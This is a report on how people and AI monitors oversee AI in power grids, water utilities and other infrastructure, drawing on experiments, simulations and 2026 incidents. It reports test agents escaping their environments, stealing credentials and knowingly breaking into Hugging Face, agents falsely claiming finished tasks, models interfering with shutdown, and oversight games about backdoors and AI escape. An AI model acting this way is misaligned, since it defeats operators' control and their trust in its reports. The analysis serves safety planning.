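In summer 2025, specialists in AI, psychology, law and philosophy met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to discuss how people can oversee AI. In the seminar's report, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, define human oversight as monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening in it, usually while the system runs, to reduce its risks sufficiently. They say that its effectiveness depends on four things. At a water utility where an AI agent sets the chlorine dose, these might mean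 the following:

- **Epistemic access:** the operator can find out what dose the agent has set and whether it is safe.
- **Causal power:** the operator can change the dose or take the agent off the job.
- **Self-control:** the operator is alert and calm enough to act on what they know.
- **Fitting intentions:** the operator wants to prevent harm, and isn't just trying to get through the shift.

An operator can meet three of these conditions and still fail. Someone with good sensors, a working stop button and good intentions may miss a drifting dose after twenty hours awake. Langer and colleagues add that a utility has to keep measuring how often its overseers detect and override wrong outputs, and adjust its oversight design in response.

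### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough. Researchers often measure it as over-reliance, the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring, some of them with an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, the tutors were also wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online participants 76 per cent, so expertise gave the tutors some protection, but not much. People who saw no suggestion were wrong significantly less often on these questions. When the AI gave written reasons, the tutors and online participants did not differ significantly.

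*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that, among 52 participants, those with higher stakes performed no better than the others and followed more of the AI's wrong recommendations. An online study can't reproduce stakes like those of a blackout, so this is weak evidence about control rooms, but it counts against assuming that serious consequences will keep operators alert.

In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's advice. Adding a language model's analysis of each case made no significant difference to their accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

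When people see the AI's answer may matter more. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence, the cases where a designer would most want a person's help. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the AI's answers made people much more accurate when it was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. In another version, people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. This avoided the over-reliance but barely improved their accuracy. A utility could apply this idea by having an engineer write down a safe range for the chlorine dose before looking at the agent's proposal. That takes time, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

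These studies all asked people to judge single answers. Overseeing an agent is harder because the agent does a whole piece of work and the overseer has to decide what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that did coding work, some of it with hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they missed defects because they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed them, or sometimes because they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

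A log showing that an operator checked every command doesn't prove that the checks could have found a fault, and neither does the operator's confidence. Regulators can test oversight better by planting faults and counting how many the operator catches than by inspecting records. Laux's justification principle also requires this kind of test.

### When a person makes the AI worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of experiments on people working with AI. It combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compares human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations.

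| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better work with an AI's help, but they improved on the AI's work only in tasks they already did better than the AI. In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

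A little algebra shows why oversight gets harder as AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *a* of cases. The overseer corrects a share *d* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs:

team error rate = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × f

The overseer lowers the error rate only if:

a × d > (1 − a) × f, or d / f > (1 − a) / a

If an AI is wrong 27 per cent of the time, *d* must be at least 2.7 times *f*. The people looking at birds managed this easily. They raised accuracy by 17 percentage points out of a possible 27, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. If the AI were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, *d* would have to be at least 99 times *f*, and few people are that selective.

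In infrastructure, however, the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If an uncorrected error costs H and a needless override costs C, the condition becomes:

a × d × H > (1 − a) × f × C

Suppose a missed error at a water utility does 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly pausing a pump. If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, oversight is worthwhile unless *f*, the share of correct decisions the overseer wrongly overrides, is more than about ten times *d*, the share of errors the overseer catches. A human overseer can therefore make the plant safer even while lowering the average accuracy of its decisions. The case for oversight is much weaker on a grid, where a needless override might itself cause a blackout. In either setting, an overseer who approves everything provides no benefit because they catch no errors.

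### Learning from feedback

The people in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. A typical study had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten of the papers included a condition that gave participants this feedback.

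Teams that got this feedback did somewhat better, though the difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. Teams that got explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner alone (−0.31), while teams that got both tended to do better than that partner (+0.30), though the uncertainty was large. No experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

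If feedback helps people oversee AI, infrastructure operators will become much better at overseeing routine work, such as a demand forecast they can check every evening, than at overseeing an AI's plans for rare storms.

### Simulated control rooms

Experiments closer to infrastructure are fewer, and they mostly test whether AI helps operators rather than whether operators catch its mistakes. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 47 participants dealt with a series of faults in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI that detected the fault and recommended a procedure with specific settings, and the other did not. The AI reduced participants' reported workload and improved their awareness of what was happening in the plant.

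Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a system that identifies the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent. The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators.

The CODA project's software predicts an air traffic controller's mental state and shifts tasks between the controller and the AI accordingly. According to IPTC-UPM, a research centre at the Technical University of Madrid, a small simulation and a further exercise with controllers showed improvements in workload, stress and fatigue. The system was still at the second of nine technology readiness levels.

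These are real benefits, and a less tired operator probably oversees better. But an operator whose work feels easier may also be checking less, and workload measures can't distinguish this from better oversight.

### GridOptions, an AI that offers a menu

Power grids provide the best-documented example of AI advice in a control room. A high-voltage line overheats if it carries too much power. When a line is close to its limit, operators can pay power stations to change their output or flip switches in substations to reroute the power. Switching costs almost nothing, but even a moderately sized grid has too many possible layouts for anyone to examine them all. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that staff at two participating grid operators still chose layouts by hand, from experience.

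Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, distinguish three ways to divide such work:

- The AI gathers information and suggests options, and people make and carry out every decision.
- People and the AI both decide and act, and keep each other informed.
- The AI runs whole functions by itself. People combine these functions and step in if something fails.

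They place GridOptions in the first group. The tool, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses in its control room, forecasts up to a day ahead and gives operators several plans for relieving congested lines, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Some plans leave more spare capacity, and others need less switching. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool's plans were significantly better than both doing nothing and the strategies that operators already knew. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) says the tool showed that even simple switching could reduce congestion by 10 to 20 per cent, though the tool covered only eight substations.

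Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect a menu of plans to reduce over-reliance, because operators have to compare options instead of accepting or rejecting one. The argument is reasonable, but they don't test it, and a menu doesn't help much if every plan on it shares the same mistake. Operators couldn't enter their own plan to compare with the tool's, which would be a useful check, and the tool didn't show them how uncertain its predictions were.

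Developers are extending the method. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) presents a way to compute all the best trade-offs for a 24-hour period, though it covers only one very congested day. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed layouts and asked whether they would make the switch and, if not, why. They then turned the operators' objections into rules for the software. The AI has to follow these rules, but they include only the knowledge that the operators thought to mention.

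AI4REALNET, the research project behind the framework, has drawn up an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The plan includes simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, as well as measures of operators' trust and workload.

### RL2Grid and automatic grid operation

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built the *RL2Grid* benchmark with several European grid operators to test what happens when a program makes the decisions that GridOptions leaves to people. The program learns by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). It controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps for a month, while lines go out of service for maintenance and, on some grids, because of random failures. Its score is the share of the month that passes before the grid collapses.

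The researchers tested three standard algorithms that controlled the grid by switching, both on their own and with a simple rule added. One rule was to do nothing while every line was below 95 per cent of its capacity. The other was to use such periods to restore the grid's original layout.

| Simulated grid | Best algorithm alone | Best algorithm with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
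| 36 substations, with random failures | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with random failures and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

A score of 0.29 means the grid lasted about nine days on average. No real operator could accept that. Real grids can also have thousands of connection points. The algorithms date from 2013 to 2018 and had at most 48 hours of computing time, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

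On the smallest grid, one algorithm's score rose from 0.07 to 0.86 when a rule stopped it from acting in quiet periods. Limiting when a program may act can therefore make it more reliable as well as easier to oversee.

Marchesini and colleagues also tried to teach safety by penalising an algorithm during training if it overloaded lines or failed to meet demand. The algorithm performed badly even on the smallest grid and broke the overload limits more severely than the versions trained without the penalty. They suspect that it struggled to learn anything well with the penalty in place. The result is another reason to enforce limits from outside the controller, as runtime assurance does.

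### The RAND grid simulation

A grid can also get into trouble when many companies each run an AI that works well by itself. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, explored this at RAND. Their model has two kinds of company. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators decide how much to buy for their customers. All of them share a penalty if the totals don't match:

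welfare = customers' benefit − production cost − λ × |demand and losses − generation|

Here λ is a large number that makes a mismatch expensive. At each step, the model picks one company at random and lets it change its plan, unless it has lost its communications. The company usually picks a profitable option but sometimes picks a poor one. The probability that it chooses option *i* is:

exp(T × payoff of i) / sum of exp(T × payoff) over all its options

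A higher T makes poor choices rarer. Companies with AI can consider every option, while those without it consider only options close to their current plan, because people tend to avoid large changes. Tapia and colleagues varied the number of companies with AI from one to twelve of each kind, and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps each. The units of welfare are arbitrary, but values closer to zero are better.

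| Version | What happened to welfare |
|---|---|
| One or three companies of each kind with AI | It rose to about −15,000 on average |
| More companies with AI | It rose faster, but more of the runs then fell towards about −4.5 million |
| AI limited to options near the current plan | It settled at about −970,000 |

The low state was about 300 times worse than the good state, and it was stable. In the version without differences between companies, no run that reached the low state recovered. The working paper is inconsistent about whether the trouble starts with six adopters of each kind or only above that number.

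The fall occurs because companies with AI choose from the full range and occasionally make a large, poor change, which can throw supply and demand far out of balance. The next company to move may be unable to compensate, or may make a mistake of its own. Companies without AI also make poor choices, but theirs are small and easy to offset. A RAND article about the study says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves. However, the model does not represent confusion, and in the working paper the operators without AI act as a buffer.

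Each company's own controls would miss this problem. Suppose a company using AI makes a large mistake once in 1,000 decisions, a rate its managers accept. If such companies make a tenth of all decisions, the chance of at least one large mistake in 1,000 steps is about 10 per cent. If they make 80 per cent of the decisions, it is about 55 per cent, and fewer cautious companies remain to absorb the shock. No company's error rate has changed, so responding would require someone who can see how many companies have adopted AI and can limit how far each may move at once.

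With such a limit, welfare was about five times better than in the low state but about 65 times worse than in the good one (third row of the table). Tapia and colleagues think a wider limit might do better. They also suggest that a central authority could restore a system that has fallen into the low state by having several companies change their plans together.

Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communications and a higher T) did not cause the problem. The simulation is exploratory and shows how the problem could arise, but not how likely it is on a real grid. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they started from, and their own model leaves out overloaded lines and spreading blackouts. The main simulations also changed one advantage at a time, so they don't cover an AI that both sees every option and rarely picks a bad one, which is probably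 closer to what a company would buy.

### AI overseeing AI

An AI monitor may share blind spots with the AI it checks, and it may also be less capable, especially if people choose a simpler model that they have more reason to trust. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the monitor and the AI it checks.

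They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tried to defeat it. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings for each game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict who will win:

overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a deficit of 400 points gives 9 per cent. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A lead of 400 points on Chatbot Arena means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent has that lead.

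| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one secret enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest of the four rates, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. As the gap grows, Debate's rate falls towards 50 per cent and the other three fall further.

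The estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

The games also differed in who gained more from extra capability. In Debate, the judges improved with general capability and the debaters didn't, so a model that specialises in judging might keep up with very persuasive opponents. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more because they wrote more backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better. An infrastructure regulator would prefer tasks like Debate, in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

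Engels and colleagues also show how small risks build up. If each new round of oversight has a probability *p* of a permanent loss of control, and rounds are a time τ apart, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is:

half-life = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

Gomez and colleagues estimated that a new model is released every 110 days. At that rate, a 1 per cent risk with each release gives a half-life of about 21 years, and a 10 per cent risk gives about two years. A developer could therefore improve safety as much by releasing models less often as by making each check better.

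The success rates are rough. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and a simulated escape is much easier than a real one. The debaters also truly opposed each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and states that it is too early to rank methods for overseeing agents.

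Later studies suggest that oversight can fail for reasons other than a gap in capability. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models monitored for a kind of mismatch that a 20-line program could detect as well as is theoretically possible. On average, the models scored 39 percentage points below that optimum. The more capable models did no better, although nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. When told exactly what to compare, models scored almost 100 per cent, so they had the ability but didn't apply it unprompted. A utility that uses an AI monitor should therefore tell it which limits to check, and use an ordinary program wherever one will do.

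An overseer can't rely on an agent to report its own failures. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and admitted failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never admitted failure, although 64 of its 331 claims to have finished were false. In some tests, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Outside monitoring helps with ordinary mistakes. In *LEASH* (2026), a weak agent passed difficult computer tasks to a stronger one, which raised the success rate from 41 to 68 per cent. Monitoring the work after the handover and stepping in at checkpoints raised it to 74 per cent, for less than one extra cent per task. The agents were trying to complete the tasks, so this gain is little evidence of how well monitoring would work on an agent trying to avoid it.

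### Rare emergencies

Laboratory tasks have to contain many errors, or researchers would have nothing to measure. The AI that judged hotel reviews was wrong about once in four cases, and the participants soon had reason to doubt it. Suppose an agent at a water utility makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 commands, and an operator reviews 100 commands a day. The operator will review commands for an average of 100 days before seeing a dangerous one. A one-hour experiment can't reproduce how those 100 days would affect the operator's attention.

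The participants are also often not the kind of people who would oversee AI in critical infrastructure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 20 of them used members of the public or online workers. About seven used a simulated AI. The tutoring experiment suggests that professionals would do somewhat better, but it doesn't show how an experienced grid dispatcher would behave.

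Small samples are another problem. Even if all 47 people in the simulated chemical plant had handled an emergency perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent by the usual statistical standard. That is far too high for an event that could poison a town's water.

A simulator also contains only the failures its designers put in. RL2Grid disconnects lines at random, but a real storm takes out neighbouring lines together, and an attacker chooses the line whose loss does the most damage. Staff who do well in a simulation have shown only that they can handle the simulated events and conditions when they know it is an exercise.

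Researchers could run better experiments on oversight by occasionally inserting dangerous AI advice into real-time simulations without warning the participants. Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026) used a simulator that would suit this in *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*. They tested an AI tool with air traffic controllers, their supervisors and the staff who manage traffic flow. The tool forecasts crowded airspace up to an hour ahead and proposes changes to flights' speed, height or direction.

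A single utility would need years to collect enough results, but a regulator could pool them. If fifty utilities each ran one such exercise a month, they would have 600 results after a year. If the staff caught the fault every time, the true miss rate for faults of that kind would probably be below 0.5 per cent.

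## Experience with deployed systems, incidents and fallbacks

Exercises like these test only the faults their designers thought of, but systems in real use also fail in unexpected ways. Examples from 2026 include AI agents that broke out of their test environments and a software fault that disrupted hospitals, courts and police. None of these incidents involved an AI agent damaging infrastructure it was running, so their lessons for a power grid are indirect.

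### How far AI acts today

Nobody has a complete list of the AI in critical infrastructure. In the UK it is hard to see where operators use AI, how much they depend on it and whether they could recover if it failed, according to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*. The technology trade body techUK asks the government in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* to map where AI is used and who is responsible for it. American operators use AI for tasks ranging from dashboards to balancing electricity loads in real time, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. Some have recently added tools that use several AI agents to help staff make decisions.

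A few systems are better documented.

| System | What the AI does | How far it acts |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, at the Dutch grid operator TenneT | Proposes ways to relieve crowded power lines | Advises |
| Google's data-centre cooling | Chooses cooling settings | Advised from 2016, has acted alone within limits since 2018 |
| Waymo's driverless cars | Carry passengers on public roads | Act alone, but ask for approval in some unusual situations |

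Operators at Google's data centres originally had to check and apply the AI's cooling settings themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the settings saved energy but took too much effort to apply, so Google let the AI send them straight to the equipment. The human check was removed because it was inconvenient, much as the dependence argument predicts. Google kept two safeguards that would suit a utility. A local control system checks each setting against its own limits, and operators can leave AI mode at any time and return to ordinary automatic rules.

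*Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), a column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, describes Waymo cars carrying passengers in Atlanta with nobody at the wheel. The cars still need human help occasionally. When a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, they crossed thousands of dark junctions without help but sent requests to Waymo's remote staff to confirm some of the crossings. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, leaving cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. A utility that required human approval only for unusual actions could face a similar backlog in a storm, when nearly every action is unusual and the operators are already busy.

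Each of these systems has one narrow job, so none is an unbounded agent. The best evidence about general agents comes from tests that went wrong.

### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had no role in infrastructure. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full capabilities. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no effect on OpenAI's products or its customers' data. An internal research prototype carried out most of the break-in.

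Staff saw signs of trouble nearly eight weeks before they stopped the tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages through a shared service, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The tests and training continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
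| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told its developer, JFrog, the next day. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A further alert showed unusual use of credentials | They investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | They found evidence linking their agents to the break-in | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
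| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its source. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem early and, at the end, acted within hours. Nearly all the delay came from working out what they had seen. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and staff had three chances before that to prevent it. The last was the clearest, because staff already knew that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, but by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. The leaders who ran the July response did not realise that agents had been messaging one another, although another team in the company had seen some of this in May. OpenAI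 concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

A water utility could have this problem in a worse form, because the evidence might be split between two companies. The utility's operators would see odd commands to the pumps, while the AI's supplier would see odd reasoning in the system's logs. Unless a contract or a regulator required them to share what they saw, each might decide that its own evidence was harmless.

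Even the developer, OpenAI, struggled to find everything it had to stop. It reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but found another version running on 29 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A safety engineer would not count that tool as an independent layer of protection, because the agents could reach part of it.

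The tests had also given the agents a reason to break rules. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier things instead. A utility could create the same pressure by telling an agent to cut the energy bill by a fifth when no permitted schedule would achieve that. Engineers should give an agent an acceptable way to report failure and check that the agent uses it.

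Commercial products have more protection than these agents had. OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. However, OpenAI ran both checks after the event, when it knew what to look for.

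### What other developers and the UN panel found

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic first found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' live systems.

Four cases in 141,000 is about one in 35,000. If Anthropic had checked a random 1 per cent of the transcripts, it would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the four cases. A regulator who inspects a sample of an agent's logs would probably miss rare events for the same reason, so an operator needs a way to search all the logs automatically. Anthropic also ran its search after another company had publicly disclosed an incident, which is a practical argument for making companies share incidents.

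In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the OpenAI case. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two possible explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem that better isolation and credentials would fix. The panel is more worried about the second, which is that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. If so, safeguards designed today might fail because agents could understand them and plan around them.

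The evidence supports both readings. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, credentials, monitoring and response, all of which ordinary engineering can improve. But OpenAI repaired the shared service in July, and the agents got past the repair almost immediately. Some of them had also reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of events. The panel replies that agents with misaligned goals have been observed in other cases, and that stopping these agents gives no assurance that more capable ones could be stopped. However, it does not predict a severe loss of control.

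Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions for losing control of an AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The first two depend mostly on the developer, so a utility can do little about them. But the utility decides what its agent can connect to, so its engineers, and a regulator who inspects their work, can do the most about the third.

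Outside scrutiny of the incident was narrower than an air crash would get. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess how the models behaved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that METR said its review would be brief and answer set questions, and was not a full investigation of the causes. Air accident investigators, by contrast, don't agree their questions with the airline beforehand. Because the outside review was limited, most of what the public knows about who saw which alert, and how they interpreted it, comes from OpenAI itself.

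### Planning to operate in isolation

OpenAI could stop its tests without interrupting an essential service such as water supply. An infrastructure operator needs another way to run its service before it can stop an AI system that the service depends on. The US government has begun asking operators to prepare such a fallback, but for cyberattacks. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, guidance on surviving a cyberattack by a hostile state. CISA advises operators to assume that attackers are already inside their operational technology and that telephone, internet and supplier connections may be unavailable.

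JP Castellanos, who works for the security company Binary Defense, explains the guidance in the trade magazine POWER. It has two aims:

- **Isolation:** the operator cuts its control systems off from suppliers and from its own business network, and keeps delivering the service. It decides in advance which customers come first, such as hospitals or military bases, and how much they need. CISA wants plans for "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated".
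- **Recovery:** if isolation fails, the operator rebuilds. It documents its systems, backs up critical files, and practises replacing equipment or switching to manual operation. Some software won't restart without contacting a licensing server, so the plan has to cover that too.

A utility that meets the first aim also has a fallback for any AI that runs in a supplier's cloud, because disconnecting cuts off that AI too. But an AI on the utility's own computers would keep running, so a successful isolation drill might not show whether staff can manage when the AI is at fault. An operator might even install a local copy of its agent to pass the drill. CISA could address this problem by asking utilities to run one drill with the AI switched off.

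Weeks of isolation are also a far harder test than the single day without AI suggested earlier, because people can work double shifts for a day but not for two months.

Castellanos warns that most utilities are less isolated than they believe and that audits often find unrecorded connections. He has an interest in saying this because his employer sells security services, but an operator can check the claim by listing its connections and then unplugging them. CISA has begun a pilot phase of operator assessments, starting with the operators that matter most for defence. An outside assessor who watches a drill is close to a societal control function, but an assessor who can only advise lacks stop authority.

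### Acting before the dependence sets in

Pendleton and colleagues are mainly concerned with timing in their Carnegie paper of December 2026. They want governments and companies to build in resilience now, because changing course later could cost too much. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in during a failure or undo it afterwards.

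As in the earlier hospital example, switching an AI off is far harder once the staff who knew the old procedures have left, so a fallback is easiest to keep while it is still the normal way of working. An operator that waits avoids building a fallback for an AI it may replace next year, but it can avoid the same problem without delay by choosing fallbacks that don't depend on the AI's design, such as trained staff and simple controllers.

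Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI helps to run power, water and communications, while the data centres behind it need all three. A blackout could disable the AI that a grid operator wants to use to restore power. Backup generators can keep a data centre running, but the control room still can't use the AI if the telephone lines to the data centre are down. Plans for restarting a grid should therefore work without the AI, even if it handles normal operations.

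Daily life's reliance on a handful of cloud companies had drawn warnings in 2024. According to techUK, most infrastructure operators buy AI rather than build it, so a similar reliance on a few companies is likely in AI.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

An outage at Microsoft, one of those companies, shows what such a dependence can lead to. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services began to fail around the world. AI did not cause the outage. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, Microsoft traced it to a software defect in the gateway servers that handle its network traffic. The defect had gone unnoticed since July.

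Two other things were going on that day. About 14 per cent of the server capacity was already out of action for an unrelated reason, and a routine switchover in Teams sent extra traffic through the gateway. When some servers stopped responding, the system moved their traffic to the others, which then stopped responding too. At the worst point over 80 per cent of them had failed. If all the traffic moves to the servers that still work, each one carries:

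load per working server = normal load ÷ share of servers still working

When 14 per cent of servers are out, the rest carry 1.16 times their normal load. The load doubles when half are out and reaches five times the normal level when 80 per cent are out. Shifting load to the remaining servers, which protects users when one server breaks, can therefore spread the failure once enough servers break.

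In a preliminary estimate, Microsoft put the disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes (EconoTimes, *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking*, 2026). Some users had trouble for longer, and Microsoft reported full recovery by Saturday 14 November (Frank, *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites*, 2026). *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală*, from the Romanian news site Realitatea Financiară, lists some of the effects. Users in 74 countries reported problems. British hospital and ambulance staff could not pass on patient data normally, Scottish courts postponed trials, and rail passengers in Germany, Britain and Canada had trouble getting tickets or information. One research institute put the losses at nearly $7 billion.

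Hospitals had come to rely on Outlook to move information about patients, though they did not run their wards on it. Each had sensibly chosen a reliable product, but nobody at any one hospital could see that the ambulance service, the courts and the railways had all chosen it too.

An outage at one AI supplier could spread to others. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* warns that customers whose AI fails may switch automatically to a rival supplier and overload it with requests. An agent may also stop halfway through a job. If an agent running a water network fails after opening three valves and before closing a fourth, the network is left in a state that nobody intended. Staff need to see which steps the agent finished, and the local controllers need a safe setting that they can return to automatically.

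The day after the Microsoft outage began, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, halted departures across the country for more than four hours because of an unrelated fault, according to CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026). Old equipment in the air traffic network had become overloaded during an upgrade, and controllers were getting unreliable information. The FAA had the authority to halt departures, and an aircraft on the ground is in a safe state. Airlines cancelled about 12,460 flights that day, and the FAA expected schedules to take until late Sunday to recover, which meant more than two days of disruption. Estimates of the harm from switching off an AI should therefore include the recovery as well as the stop.

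### Whether skills fade

Manual operation works only if people can still do the job. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that people keep their skills through practice, and that AI takes this practice away. By this argument, people would become worse overseers as AI improves, because they would do less of the work themselves. The article proposes that they regularly work without the AI, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot.

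The best-known evidence comes from hospitals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four centres in Poland where doctors examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

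The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its arrival with those in the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | About 25% |

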